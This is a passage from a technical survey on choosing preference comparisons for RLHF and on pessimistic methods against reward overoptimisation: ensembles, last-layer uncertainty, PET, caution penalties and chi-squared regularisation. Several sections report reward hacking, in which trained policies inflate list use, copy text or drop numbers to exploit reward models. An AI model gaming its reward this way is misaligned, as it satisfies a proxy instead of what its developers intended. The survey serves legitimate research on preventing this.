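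For each rival, let u be the feature difference between the best option and the rival, and Δ the reward gap. Soare and colleagues' ideal design minimises the largest value of uᵀM⁻¹u/Δ², so it requires more precision where the gap is small. Computing this design requires the true rewards, so they approximate it in phases, eliminating options as evidence accumulates. Designs fixed in advance needed more samples as the number of features rose from 2 to 10, while the phased method needed close to the ideal number. For policy training, though, distinguishing options with nearly equal rewards brings little benefit for the labels it requires.

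In *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*, Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019) study a setting where the options a learner measures can differ from those it will choose among. In one example, a bartender has a customer taste affordable whiskies to learn which expensive one to recommend. This transductive setting suits preference data because the compared answers need not be the ones the final policy gives.

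For any method that finds the best option with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the true rewards are, they prove that the expected number of labels is at least

σ² log(1/(2.4δ)) · min_w max_u uᵀS(w)⁻¹u/Δ²,

where σ² is the noise variance, w is the design, and S(w) is the weighted average of zzᵀ over the measured vectors z. In the 100-answer example with δ = 0.05, this comes to more than 1,000 labels. The pessimistic rule found B 99% of the time with only 400, but this doesn't contradict the bound, because the rule fails when another answer is best. The design that attains the minimum gives B just 9% of the labels. To establish that B is the best answer, a developer must rule out all 99 rivals, whereas pessimism only needs evidence that B is good.

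Fiez and colleagues also prove that a design fixed without knowledge of the rewards can require a factor of d more labels than one tailored to them. Their algorithm, RAGE, avoids most of these extra labels by working in rounds. In each round it chooses measurements to estimate the differences between the remaining options, collects enough labels to halve the smallest gap it can detect, and drops clearly worse options. *Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits* (2026) also targets these differences instead of using G-optimal design. Developers can collect preference labels in rounds too, as Shen and colleagues do.

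### PILAF: sampling pairs according to the policy

Finding the single best answer is a stricter goal than training a good policy, which can spread its probability over many answers. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, choose comparisons according to their effect on the policy's KL-regularised objective, J. As in DPO, the current policy π has an implied reward r = β log(π/π_ref). PILAF uses it to form two variants of the policy:

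π⁺ ∝ π·e^r and π⁻ ∝ π·e^(−r).

The variant π⁺ favours answers that the current policy π makes more likely than the reference policy does, and π⁻ shifts π back towards the reference. PILAF draws both answers from π for half of the comparisons, and one answer each from π⁺ and π⁻ for the other half.

This mixture makes up for the low information in predictable comparisons. In the exact version of the method, which also weights the prompts, a pair with implied reward difference Δ appears in proportion to

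π(y₁)π(y₂)(1 + cosh Δ).

The factor p(1 − p) equals 1/(2(1 + cosh Δ)), so the two cancel if the implied reward is correct. The information matrix is then proportional to the covariance of the features (for a neural network, the reward gradients) among the policy's answers. Feng and colleagues show that, at the optimal policy, this covariance also determines the curvature of J. The labels therefore give the most precise estimates in the directions where an error would reduce J most. The resulting loss is of order d/n for large n, whatever the true reward function is.

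The PILAF experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A reward model supplied the labels and also scored the final policies. In the second round of a two-round procedure, PILAF reached an average reward of −9.80 at a KL divergence of 25.0 from the reference, compared with −10.16 at 35.2 for ordinary sampling. It matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. When labels arrived throughout training, PILAF and ordinary sampling ended with nearly equal rewards, −4.88 and −4.96, but PILAF's KL divergence was 15.4, compared with 21.5 for ordinary sampling. Generating answers with PILAF took about 1.5 times as much compute.

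PILAF can't improve the first round of labelling. Before any preference training, π equals π_ref, so the implied reward is zero and both variants are identical to the reference policy. A developer who collects all the labels at that point gets ordinary sampling.

### A criterion for the first round of labels

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) addresses this first round. The developer generates a pool of answers from the reference policy, chooses n pairs for annotators to label, and trains a policy on the labelled pairs with DPO. The aim is to choose the pairs that maximise the trained policy's J.

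Their criterion involves two matrices. In the linear case, Σ is the average of zzᵀ under the design, up to a constant factor, and I is the average over prompts of the covariance of the features among the optimal policy's answers. The best design minimises

tr(IΣ†),

where Σ† is the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ in the directions that the labels cover and is zero in the others. This is a form of V-optimality whose targets are the answers that the optimal policy gives, measured from their mean. An error in a feature that hardly varies among those answers has little effect on the criterion.

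The proof has three steps:

1. Han and colleagues show that the loss in J is between two constant multiples of δᵀIδ, where δ is the error in the policy's parameters. The loss equals β times the KL divergence from the trained policy to the optimal one. This divergence is zero at the optimum and grows quadratically for small errors.
2. For DPO, they show that the training loss curves upwards at least as much as a multiple of Σ, while random noise in the labels contributes a gradient with covariance at most Σ/(4n). Together these limit the average of δᵀIδ to a multiple of tr(IΣ†)/n.
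3. For a lower bound, they use the van Trees inequality, which limits the precision of any estimator when the parameters come from a smooth prior. No method that trains on n labels from the design can have an average loss below another multiple of tr(IΣ†)/n, where the trace is also averaged over the prior.

The upper and lower bounds therefore have the same form:

loss ≤ C₁ tr(IΣ†)/n and average loss ≥ C₂ tr(IΣ†)/n.

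The upper bound holds with high probability once n is large enough, and the lower bound holds on average over the prior. They match only up to constants, which can differ greatly. For example, the proof's lower limit on the eigenvalues of I contains the factor (e^(−2α)/k)², where α limits the size of the policy's logits and k is the number of answers per prompt. With α = 5 and k = 8, this factor is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. It is sensible to minimise the quantity in the bounds, but halving it isn't guaranteed to improve a particular policy.

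The quantity I depends on the optimal policy, as does Σ for a neural policy. The optimal policy is unknown before labelling, so Han and colleagues substitute the reference policy. They prove that the resulting plug-in design has a criterion value within a constant factor of the best possible, where the constant depends on the distance between the two policies' parameters.

### Tests of the policy-weighted design

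Han and colleagues first ran simulations with known rewards. They compared the plug-in design with the ideal design, with uniform sampling of pairs, and with sampling answers from the reference policy. The plug-in and ideal designs performed almost equally well, and both reached a given loss with fewer labels than uniform sampling. Sampling from the reference policy did poorly because that policy was far from uniform in these tests, so the same likely answers kept appearing and others received almost no labels.

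They then trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. In one test they had 1,000 prompts with two answers each and chose 175 pairs to label. In another they had 175 prompts with eight answers each and chose one pair per prompt. Their design gave higher rewards at a given KL divergence in both tests, averaged over 30 runs in the first and 80 in the second. For the final test they trained Pythia 2.8B on 50% or 60% of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Their design had the higher win rate at all three sampling temperatures. They used 500 prompts at each temperature, so a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

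The baselines in the language model tests were weak. The baseline for selecting prompts took the first 175 pairs, and the one for selecting answers compared the first two the model generated. On Anthropic's data, the baseline took the first n comparisons in the pool. None of these tests included a D-optimal design, so they can't show whether weighting directions by their effect on the policy is better than covering all directions. Taking the first n comparisons could also do worse than random selection if similar conversations appear together in the file.

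The tests also depart from the theory. Han and colleagues used GPT-2 Large's hidden states as features, which have 1,280 entries, so 175 labelled pairs cannot cover every direction. Like Liu and colleagues, they added a small multiple of the identity matrix, but this doesn't supply the missing information. For Pythia, they reduced the features to 128 dimensions before computing the design.

### What policy-weighted designs assume

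The quadratic approximation in these methods requires errors that are already well below β. The 100-answer example shows what can happen when they are larger. Suppose the reference policy gives A and the 100 candidates equal probability, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy then chooses B 99.5% of the time. With 400 labels, the ideal design under Han and colleagues' criterion puts about 37 on B and three or four on each of the other answers, which improves the criterion by 40% over an even split. Yet a greedy choice finds B less than 0.1% of the time with this design, compared with 8% with an even split. The pessimistic rule finds B about a third of the time with the same design. Even reducing the standard error to 0.1 for every answer, which is still not well below β, would take 40,000 labels.

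The labels must also cover every direction that comparisons could reveal. Without this condition, the pseudoinverse would assign zero error to unlabelled directions. Putting all 400 labels on B would then score 0.0045 on the criterion, far better than the 0.54 of the ideal design that covers every answer. Han and colleagues exclude such designs by assumption, and in practice adding the identity matrix gives unlabelled directions a large variance.

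The plug-in design relies on a reference policy close to the optimal one. Nothing in the example's reference policy indicates that B is special, so the plug-in design is the even split. PILAF has a similar limitation, since its theory describes sampling near the optimal policy.

Pessimism requires none of these conditions. With the concentrated data, it found B although the other 99 answers had standard errors of 2, and it would have worked even with no labels on them. But it can't find a good answer that the labels barely cover.

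Outside knowledge can help even if it doesn't identify the best answer. If the developer can narrow the 100 candidates to three that include the good one, each of those three can receive 133 labels. The pessimistic rule then finds the good answer about 99% of the time, whichever one it is.

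## Penalising uncertainty in neural reward models

The pessimistic rule worked in the 100-answer example because its standard errors were correct. For a linear reward, they can be computed from M. A neural reward model with 7 billion weights would need an information matrix with 7 billion rows and columns, and even if a developer could compute it, the linear formulas would only be approximate. Researchers therefore estimate uncertainty with less computation, using the disagreement between several reward models, the last layer of a single model, or how unusual an answer is. Developers can also skip the estimate and train the reward model to score answers as low as it can while still fitting the labels.

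### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task. If its members score an answer very differently, the labels probably don't settle how good that answer is. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean;
- the worst case, which is the lowest score;
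- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

The mean isn't pessimistic, because one member that greatly overrates an answer still raises its score. The worst case is pessimistic, but only mildly in a small ensemble. If five scores are independent and normal, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean, whereas the confidence ellipsoid for 36 features subtracts 7.1 standard errors. The variance penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so a λ that suits one reward model may not suit another.

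Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 overoptimisation experiment with open models. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same comparisons, covering 46,000 prompts. The proxies differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. In some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

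With best-of-n sampling, up to n = 12,500, ensembles of the 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single proxy when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimisation, but using the worst case or penalising variance prevented it. In reinforcement learning, these last two rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which made the final policy much worse. For best-of-n, the researchers set the weight on the variance penalty, λ, to 0.5 because that value performed best. A developer without a gold model couldn't choose λ that way, although most reasonable values worked well.

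Changing the seed may not reveal uncertainty. Logistic regression has a single best fit when the labels cover every direction, so five runs on the same labels would end with the same weights and show no disagreement, whether there were 100 labels or 100,000. Fitting each member to a fresh resample of the labels would recover a covariance of about M⁻¹/n, but Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data because smaller training sets led to worse reward models. Neural networks have many fits of similar quality, and in practice their disagreement started much higher when some labels were flipped. It then rose to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy optimised the mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1.

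### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human preferences instead of a gold model's labels and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using a different random seed for each. They then fine-tuned each model with five further seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. On held-out human comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

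Each member's scores for a prompt can include an arbitrary constant, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to give the members a common zero point before combining their scores. Suppose one member scores two answers at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 5 and 7. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score for each answer, which gives 1 and 0. The second member has no effect on the result, even though it prefers the second answer more strongly than the first member prefers the first. To prevent this, the researchers added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. Subtracting the score of a baseline answer would also remove the constants.

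Ensembles of models pretrained with different seeds did best. The results below are for the largest models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, using best-of-n sampling. Win rates are measured against the policy before optimisation.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

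Both ensembles in the table used the mean of their members' rewards. Subtracting one standard deviation made little difference, so most of the benefit came from averaging, which has no penalty to tune. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Ensembles also did better when the judge was a general language model that had not been trained on those preferences, but its scores showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

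The ensembles did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking. In the helpfulness comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so the hacking could not be detected from disagreement between them.

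Disagreement between ensemble members can understate the error in their average because it doesn't reflect errors they share. Suppose five members share an error with standard deviation 1, and each also has an independent error of the same size. The error in their average then has a standard deviation of about 1.1, but the standard error estimated from their disagreement is only 0.45. Adding members would reduce this estimate towards zero but leave the shared error unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the policy to regions far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same way.

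### One formula for the three rules

The three ways of combining an ensemble can look like unrelated heuristics. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them all from one expression. They treat an answer's reward r as a random variable with distribution p, which for an ensemble gives each member's score equal weight. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward low, but pays a cost for moving away from p. The result is

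min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p)} = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The adversary's best choice of Q is proportional to p(r)exp(−r/β), which moves weight towards low scores. When β is very large, Q stays close to p and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the formula gives the lowest score. If p is normal with mean μ and variance s², the formula gives exactly μ − s²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the variance penalty is an approximation that leaves out everything beyond the variance.

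Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 |

At β = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two low scores from 20% to 83%. The variance penalty is too lenient here because it doesn't depend on the direction of the disagreement, which is all on the low side. For β below 0.3 it is too severe and gives a result below every member's score. A rival answer that all ten members scored at 1 would keep that score under every rule. It would rank below the disputed answer under the mean, but above it under both pessimistic rules at β = 1.

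Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from five members. Even the variance estimate then has a relative error of about 71%. They also propose using the β of the policy's KL penalty in the formula for λ, so that λ needs no tuning. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal, and past experiments suggest that equating them could be a serious mistake. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in reinforcement learning, including with a KL penalty of 0.01, for which the formula would have set λ to 50.

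The formula also doesn't establish that uncertainty should lower a reward. Hahami and colleagues derive a version with the opposite sign, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], by treating policy training as Bayesian inference. This version would give the disputed answer a score of 1.79 when β = 1, which is above the mean. The pessimistic version follows only if the developer wants protection against an adversary. The paper reports no experiments, so its proposed setting of λ hasn't been tested against a gold model or human judges.

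### Uncertainty from the last layer

A full ensemble needs several reward models in memory during training. Training several linear output layers on one shared network uses less memory. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three output layers achieved gold scores similar to those of three separate models. Because the output layers share their features, they can differ only in how they weight those features, so the linear formula can calculate the uncertainty directly.

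Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do this in a method called AdvPO. They freeze the trained reward model and take its last-layer outputs as the features φ. An answer's width is

b√(φᵀM_D⁻¹φ),

where M_D is the sum of φφᵀ over every answer in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. This is the same kind of quantity that a G-optimal design keeps small. The inverse can be computed once before policy training. With 4,096 features, each later width takes about 17 million multiplications, which is very little compared with running a model of 7 billion parameters.

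AdvPO then applies the pessimism of the linear model to the whole policy. With reference answers as the baseline, it maximises

vᵀθ̂ − b√(vᵀM_D⁻¹v),

minus the usual KL penalty. For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues rewrite this as an adjusted score for each answer,

r̂(x, y) − b · φᵀM_D⁻¹v / √(vᵀM_D⁻¹v).

If the policy has already moved in an uncertain direction, an answer that would move it further that way loses score, and one that would move it back gains score. This is provably less conservative than penalising every answer separately, because opposite changes can cancel.

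However, M_D adds up the features of single answers, while comparisons give information only about the feature differences z. Suppose every labelled answer is in English, one feature records this, and the other features average zero. Comparing these answers gives no information about the value of writing in English, but after 10,000 comparisons M_D contains 20,000 observations of the feature. A policy that switched to another language would therefore get a penalty of only 0.007b for that change. A matrix built from feature differences would give that change an unlimited width.

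Zhang and colleagues derive the width for an infinitely wide network, and their bound also includes a constant term that the method drops. They argue that a constant doesn't matter when comparing answers. But this constant only limits the size of the remaining error. The error can be positive for one answer and negative for another, so it can still change which answer is better.

They trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies using both GPT-4 and human labellers, because GPT-4's judgements depended on the order of the answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

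| AdvPO compared with | Anthropic's dataset: won / lost | TL;DR: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with reference answers | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| The same widths, applied to each answer | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 43.0 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

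Much of the gain on TL;DR seems to come from the reference answers, which were of high quality there. AdvPO led ordinary training by 57 percentage points, but by only 16 when ordinary training also used the reference answers. The 16-point lead is a better estimate of what pessimism contributed. The theory describes b only as depending on the dataset and the confidence level, so a developer has to tune it.

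When the features are frozen, the width doesn't reflect errors in them. If the network gives almost the same features to an answer with a real citation and one with an invented citation, both get almost the same score and width. The width will be small if the training data contained many answers with those features. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly object that this kind of uncertainty accounts for the limited number of labels but not for what the network learned in pretraining. Their experiments suggest the omission is serious, because reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed much more than those that shared one.

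An optimal design based on the same features has the same problem. It gives little weight to comparing the real and invented citations because their feature difference is close to zero. Combining such a design with a last-layer penalty therefore gives no extra protection against this error. An ensemble with varied pretraining might detect it if some members represent the difference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to the last layer as a limitation and suggest using earlier layers as well.

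### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

An ensemble flags an answer only if at least one of its members gives it a low score. A developer can instead search for a reward function that fits the labels and scores the policy's answers as low as possible. In the list example, lists were equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so a reward model could probably penalise them and still predict the labels well. None of the five ensemble members penalised lists, but a direct search might find a reward model that does.

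Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, carry out this search with a method called PET. They choose the reward model r that solves

min over r, max over π, of V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref) + c·L(r).

V_r(π) is the policy's average reward under r, L(r) is the prediction loss on the labels, and c sets how closely r must fit them. A larger c means less pessimism. This is close to the approach of Zhan and colleagues, with their likelihood constraint turned into a penalty. The difference is that the output is a reward model, which developers can then use to train any policy.

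Minimax training is often unstable because the policy and the reward model keep changing in response to each other. PET avoids training a policy by considering only best-of-n policies. Among these, the one that selects with r itself gets the highest reward under r, so sampling solves the inner maximisation. The procedure is:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on the labels.
2. For each prompt in a batch, sample several answers from a fixed model and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
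3. Adjust the reward model to lower this answer's score relative to a reference answer, while still predicting the labels well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train the policy on the final reward model.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound under the assumptions that rewards lie between −R and R and that the true reward is in the model class. With a suitable c, the final best-of-n policy's loss relative to any other best-of-n policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

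(1 + e^R)² (C² + 1) √(6 log(N/δ)) / (4√n),

where C is the coverage coefficient of Zhan and colleagues for the other policy, N measures the size of the reward class and n is the number of labels. This is single-policy coverage again. The bound grows with C² instead of C because c is fixed without knowing C. Numerically it is very loose. With R = 3, C = 1, log(N/δ) = 40 and 100,000 labels, it comes to about 11, although no policy can lose more than 6.

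The experiments used 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise TL;DR posts. Another language model, Qwen 2.5 32B, judged how often these summaries were better than ones written by people. PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2% with best-of-64 sampling, and the results for reinforcement learning were more striking.

| Reward model | With KL penalty: win rate (KL divergence) | Without KL penalty: win rate (KL divergence) |
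|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model ruined the policy, but training against PET's reward model did not. This is good evidence that PET removed errors the policy would otherwise have exploited. It is weaker evidence that PET produces better summaries, because the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did almost as well. In direct comparisons with six other models, PET's policy had win rates between 50.1% and 72.0%.

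The theorem doesn't explain the result obtained without a KL penalty. It covers best-of-n policies, and best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 from the model that supplies the answers, while the policy trained without a KL penalty reached a divergence of 114.

Xu and colleagues also trained models to write positive film reviews. The same language model labelled the data and scored the results, so it served as a gold model. PET scored 98.3, and DPO, the next best method, scored 95.0. Xu and colleagues set the strength of pessimism, 1/c, to 0.1, following the settings of the original DPO experiments. DPO has no corresponding term, so there is little reason to expect this value to be right for PET.

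### Penalising unusual answers at selection time

Developers can also apply pessimism after training, when best-of-n sampling picks an answer. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract a penalty for unusual answers from the reward scores before choosing. This reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching states its network can't predict.

Their error signal comes from a second network, called the predictor:

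1. Generate answers to a set of training prompts with the language model that will later supply the candidates. No preference labels are needed.
2. Pass the answers through the frozen reward model and record its internal activations at a chosen layer.
3. Train the predictor to reproduce these activations.
4. For each new candidate, measure the squared difference between the predictor's output and the reward model's activations. Subtract a multiple of it from the reward, and choose the candidate with the highest result.

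The prediction error should be small for answers like those in step 1 and large for others. It therefore measures how typical an answer is of the language model's output, not how many labels bear on its reward. A typical answer could still have a very uncertain reward if annotators never compared anything like it.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on Llama 3.2 3B's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks mostly outside mathematics. They scored the selected answers against the benchmarks' correct answers. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy with 512.

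| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and the reward model still helped slightly. On the other two benchmarks, the best rule did not use the reward model at all. Selecting the most typical answer works here for the same reason that choosing the option with the most observations can work well, which is that the data come from a good policy. But typicality isn't a lower bound on reward, and the method provides no way to tell in advance that the reward model should be ignored.

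Some of the gain comes from formatting. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final number after a special marker. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another problem, a short, correct answer with the marker rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that most answers to easy problems contain the right number but some don't follow the required format, and that the penalty filters those out. A simple format check could achieve part of the same gain.

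The researchers chose the penalty's weight by trying six values on GSM8K, the benchmark they also used for the main result. They scaled rewards and penalties to have equal variance, then varied the weight from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (penalty alone). A weight of 0.8 did best, and 0.6 was nearly as good. On the other benchmarks, 0.8 was too low and the penalty alone did best. Adding a chi-squared penalty on distance from the original model gave about the same stability as caution alone.

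Yu and colleagues also prove that caution helps in a linear model where the estimated reward is correct in some directions and wrong in the rest. If the wrong part varies as much as the true reward, ordinary best-of-n obtains 71% of the best true reward among the candidates, however many there are. With caution, the share approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows. But in this model the true reward under ordinary best-of-n also keeps rising, so the proof doesn't cover the decline seen in the experiments. The proof also assumes that the predictor's training answers vary only in the directions where the reward is correct, whereas in the experiments they came from the same language model as the candidates.

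### Calibration

All these penalties rely on some relation between measured uncertainty and actual error. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, explicitly assumes that the average error is at most some increasing function of the uncertainty. Calibration is a stricter requirement. It means that errors are as large as the interval widths imply, so that 95% intervals, for example, contain the true reward 95% of the time.

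Zhang and colleagues tested the relation on answers that a policy produced during optimisation, where it matters most. They used a 13-billion-parameter gold model and 7-billion-parameter proxies. The last-layer width grew with the gap between proxy and gold scores on both Anthropic's dataset and TL;DR. The disagreement between three 3-billion-parameter models did not rise consistently with the gap on TL;DR, and using five models didn't fix this. The test shows that the last-layer width can identify less reliable answers, but not that it has the right size, because multiplying every width by ten would make the policy far more cautious without changing the correlation.

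Calibrated uncertainty on individual answers is also not enough once a policy selects among many. If a thousand answers are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest estimate is about 3.2 standard errors too high on average (the winner's curse), so a penalty of two standard errors still leaves it 1.2 standard errors too high.

Hahami and colleagues attribute some miscalibration to the Bradley–Terry loss, which treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. They recommend recording how confident annotators are and training with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability. More informative labels should help, but the loss isn't the problem, because the logarithmic loss also rewards accurate probabilities. If different annotators label similar pairs, their disagreements show which preferences are close. This information disappears when a gold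 model always marks the higher-scoring answer as preferred, or when developers keep only the majority vote.

Better preference probabilities would not guarantee better widths. A reward model can correctly predict that annotators will split 70 to 30 on familiar pairs and still be overconfident about unfamiliar answers. Held-out comparisons can't reveal this overconfidence, because they come from the same distribution as the training data. To check for it, a developer could reserve some of the labelling budget for comparing the optimised policy's answers with the baseline's, but then the data would no longer be strictly offline.

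## Penalising distance from the data-generating policy

An uncertainty penalty works only if the measured uncertainty is about the right size, which is hard to achieve for a neural reward model. Developers can instead penalise a quantity that is easier to compute, the density ratio between the trained policy and the policy that generated the labelled answers. A large ratio means that the trained policy relies on an answer that is rare or absent in the data.

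### Density ratios and shared features

Let π_data be the distribution of the labelled answers. A policy's coverage can then be measured by its average density ratio,

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_data(y|x)].

C is 1 if the two policies agree.

Suppose each labelled pair consists of two independent draws from π_data, and let ε be the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward differences over such pairs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in a policy's estimated advantage over π_data is at most

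ε√((C − 1)/2).

The corresponding bound in the linear model is ε√(vᵀS⁻¹v). Both bounds are worst cases, but the density-ratio bound covers reward errors that are any function of the answer, while the feature bound covers only errors that are linear in the features.

The two can differ greatly. Take the earlier tree, with two choices at each of 20 steps and about a million possible answers. Suppose each step has an unknown weight, and the reward is the sum of the weights at the steps where the policy takes the first option. The data-generating policy makes every choice at random. For a policy that always takes the first option, C is about a million, so √((C − 1)/2) is 724. But every labelled answer provides information about all 20 weights, and √(vᵀS⁻¹v) is only 3.2. With 10,000 comparisons of near-ties, the standard error of this policy's advantage is 0.06, even though there is only a 2%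 chance that at least one of those comparisons includes the answer it gives.

This advantage depends on the features being right. Suppose the 20 first options contradict each other when combined, so that the answer containing all of them is 5 worse than the sum of its weights. The labels will almost certainly not reveal this. The linear model would give a 95% interval of about ±0.13 around an estimate that is 5 too high, whereas the density ratio would correctly show that the data barely cover the answer.

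### Why a KL penalty is not enough

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the usual KL penalty is too weak to provide this protection, even when the labelled answers came from the reference policy. The penalty does keep a policy close to the reference policy, but KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, and the possible error depends on the ratio itself.

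Suppose a policy gives a rare answer half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The table shows what happens as the answer becomes rarer.

| Probability under the reference policy | Expected appearances in 10,000 comparisons | KL divergence | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 1.6 | 25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3.9 | 2,500 |
| 1 in a million | 0.02 | 6.2 | 250,000 |

In each row, the answer has a hundredth as many labels as in the previous row, so the standard error of its reward grows tenfold. √C also grows tenfold, but the KL divergence rises by only 2.3.

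The chi-squared divergence, D = (C − 1)/2, does keep pace. Consider a policy trained to maximise its estimated reward minus βD. Its advantage can be overestimated by at most ε√D, and

ε√D − βD ≤ ε²/(4β)

for every possible D. However far the policy moves, its penalised estimate can therefore exceed its true advantage by at most ε²/(4β). The KL penalty offers no comparable limit, because D can grow exponentially with KL divergence.

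The penalty also holds back good policies. If the best policy has divergence D*, the total loss relative to it is at most

ε√D* + βD* + ε²/(4β).

The second and third terms are the losses from too much and too little caution, respectively. Setting β to ε/(2√D*) minimises the sum, which is then 2ε√D*. This is twice the largest possible error in the best policy's estimated advantage, just as the pessimistic loss in the linear model was at most twice the width. Huang and colleagues prove a result of this form with looser constants.

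Any penalty on distance can be too strict when features generalise well. In the tree example, the policy that always takes the first option has a KL divergence of 13.9 and a chi-squared divergence of about half a million, even though the labels determine its reward accurately. Xu and colleagues similarly criticise KL penalties, which would have excluded the successful policy they trained without one.

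### χPO, a one-line change to DPO

Write t = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for the density ratio of an answer relative to the reference policy. DPO, which fits the policy to the comparisons directly, treats β log t as the answer's reward and minimises the average of

−log σ(β log t₊ − β log t₋),

where t₊ belongs to the preferred answer and t₋ to the rejected one.

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, replaces log t with t + log t and clips the difference between the two implied rewards to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. The new function comes from using the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences as the penalty. At the optimum, the reward equals β(t + log t) plus a constant for each prompt, so the reward can be written in terms of the policy, as in DPO. A chi-squared penalty alone would set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward of those answers could not be recovered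 from the policy. The KL term prevents this, and the guarantee has the same form even if the KL term is given a much smaller weight.

For large t, the added term dominates. Suppose β = 0.1 and one answer has a reward 1 higher than another whose probability hasn't changed. To represent this difference, DPO multiplies the better answer's probability by about 22,000, and χPO by about 9.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss relative to any policy π* is at most of order

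V e^(2R) √(C(π*) log(|Π|/δ)/n),

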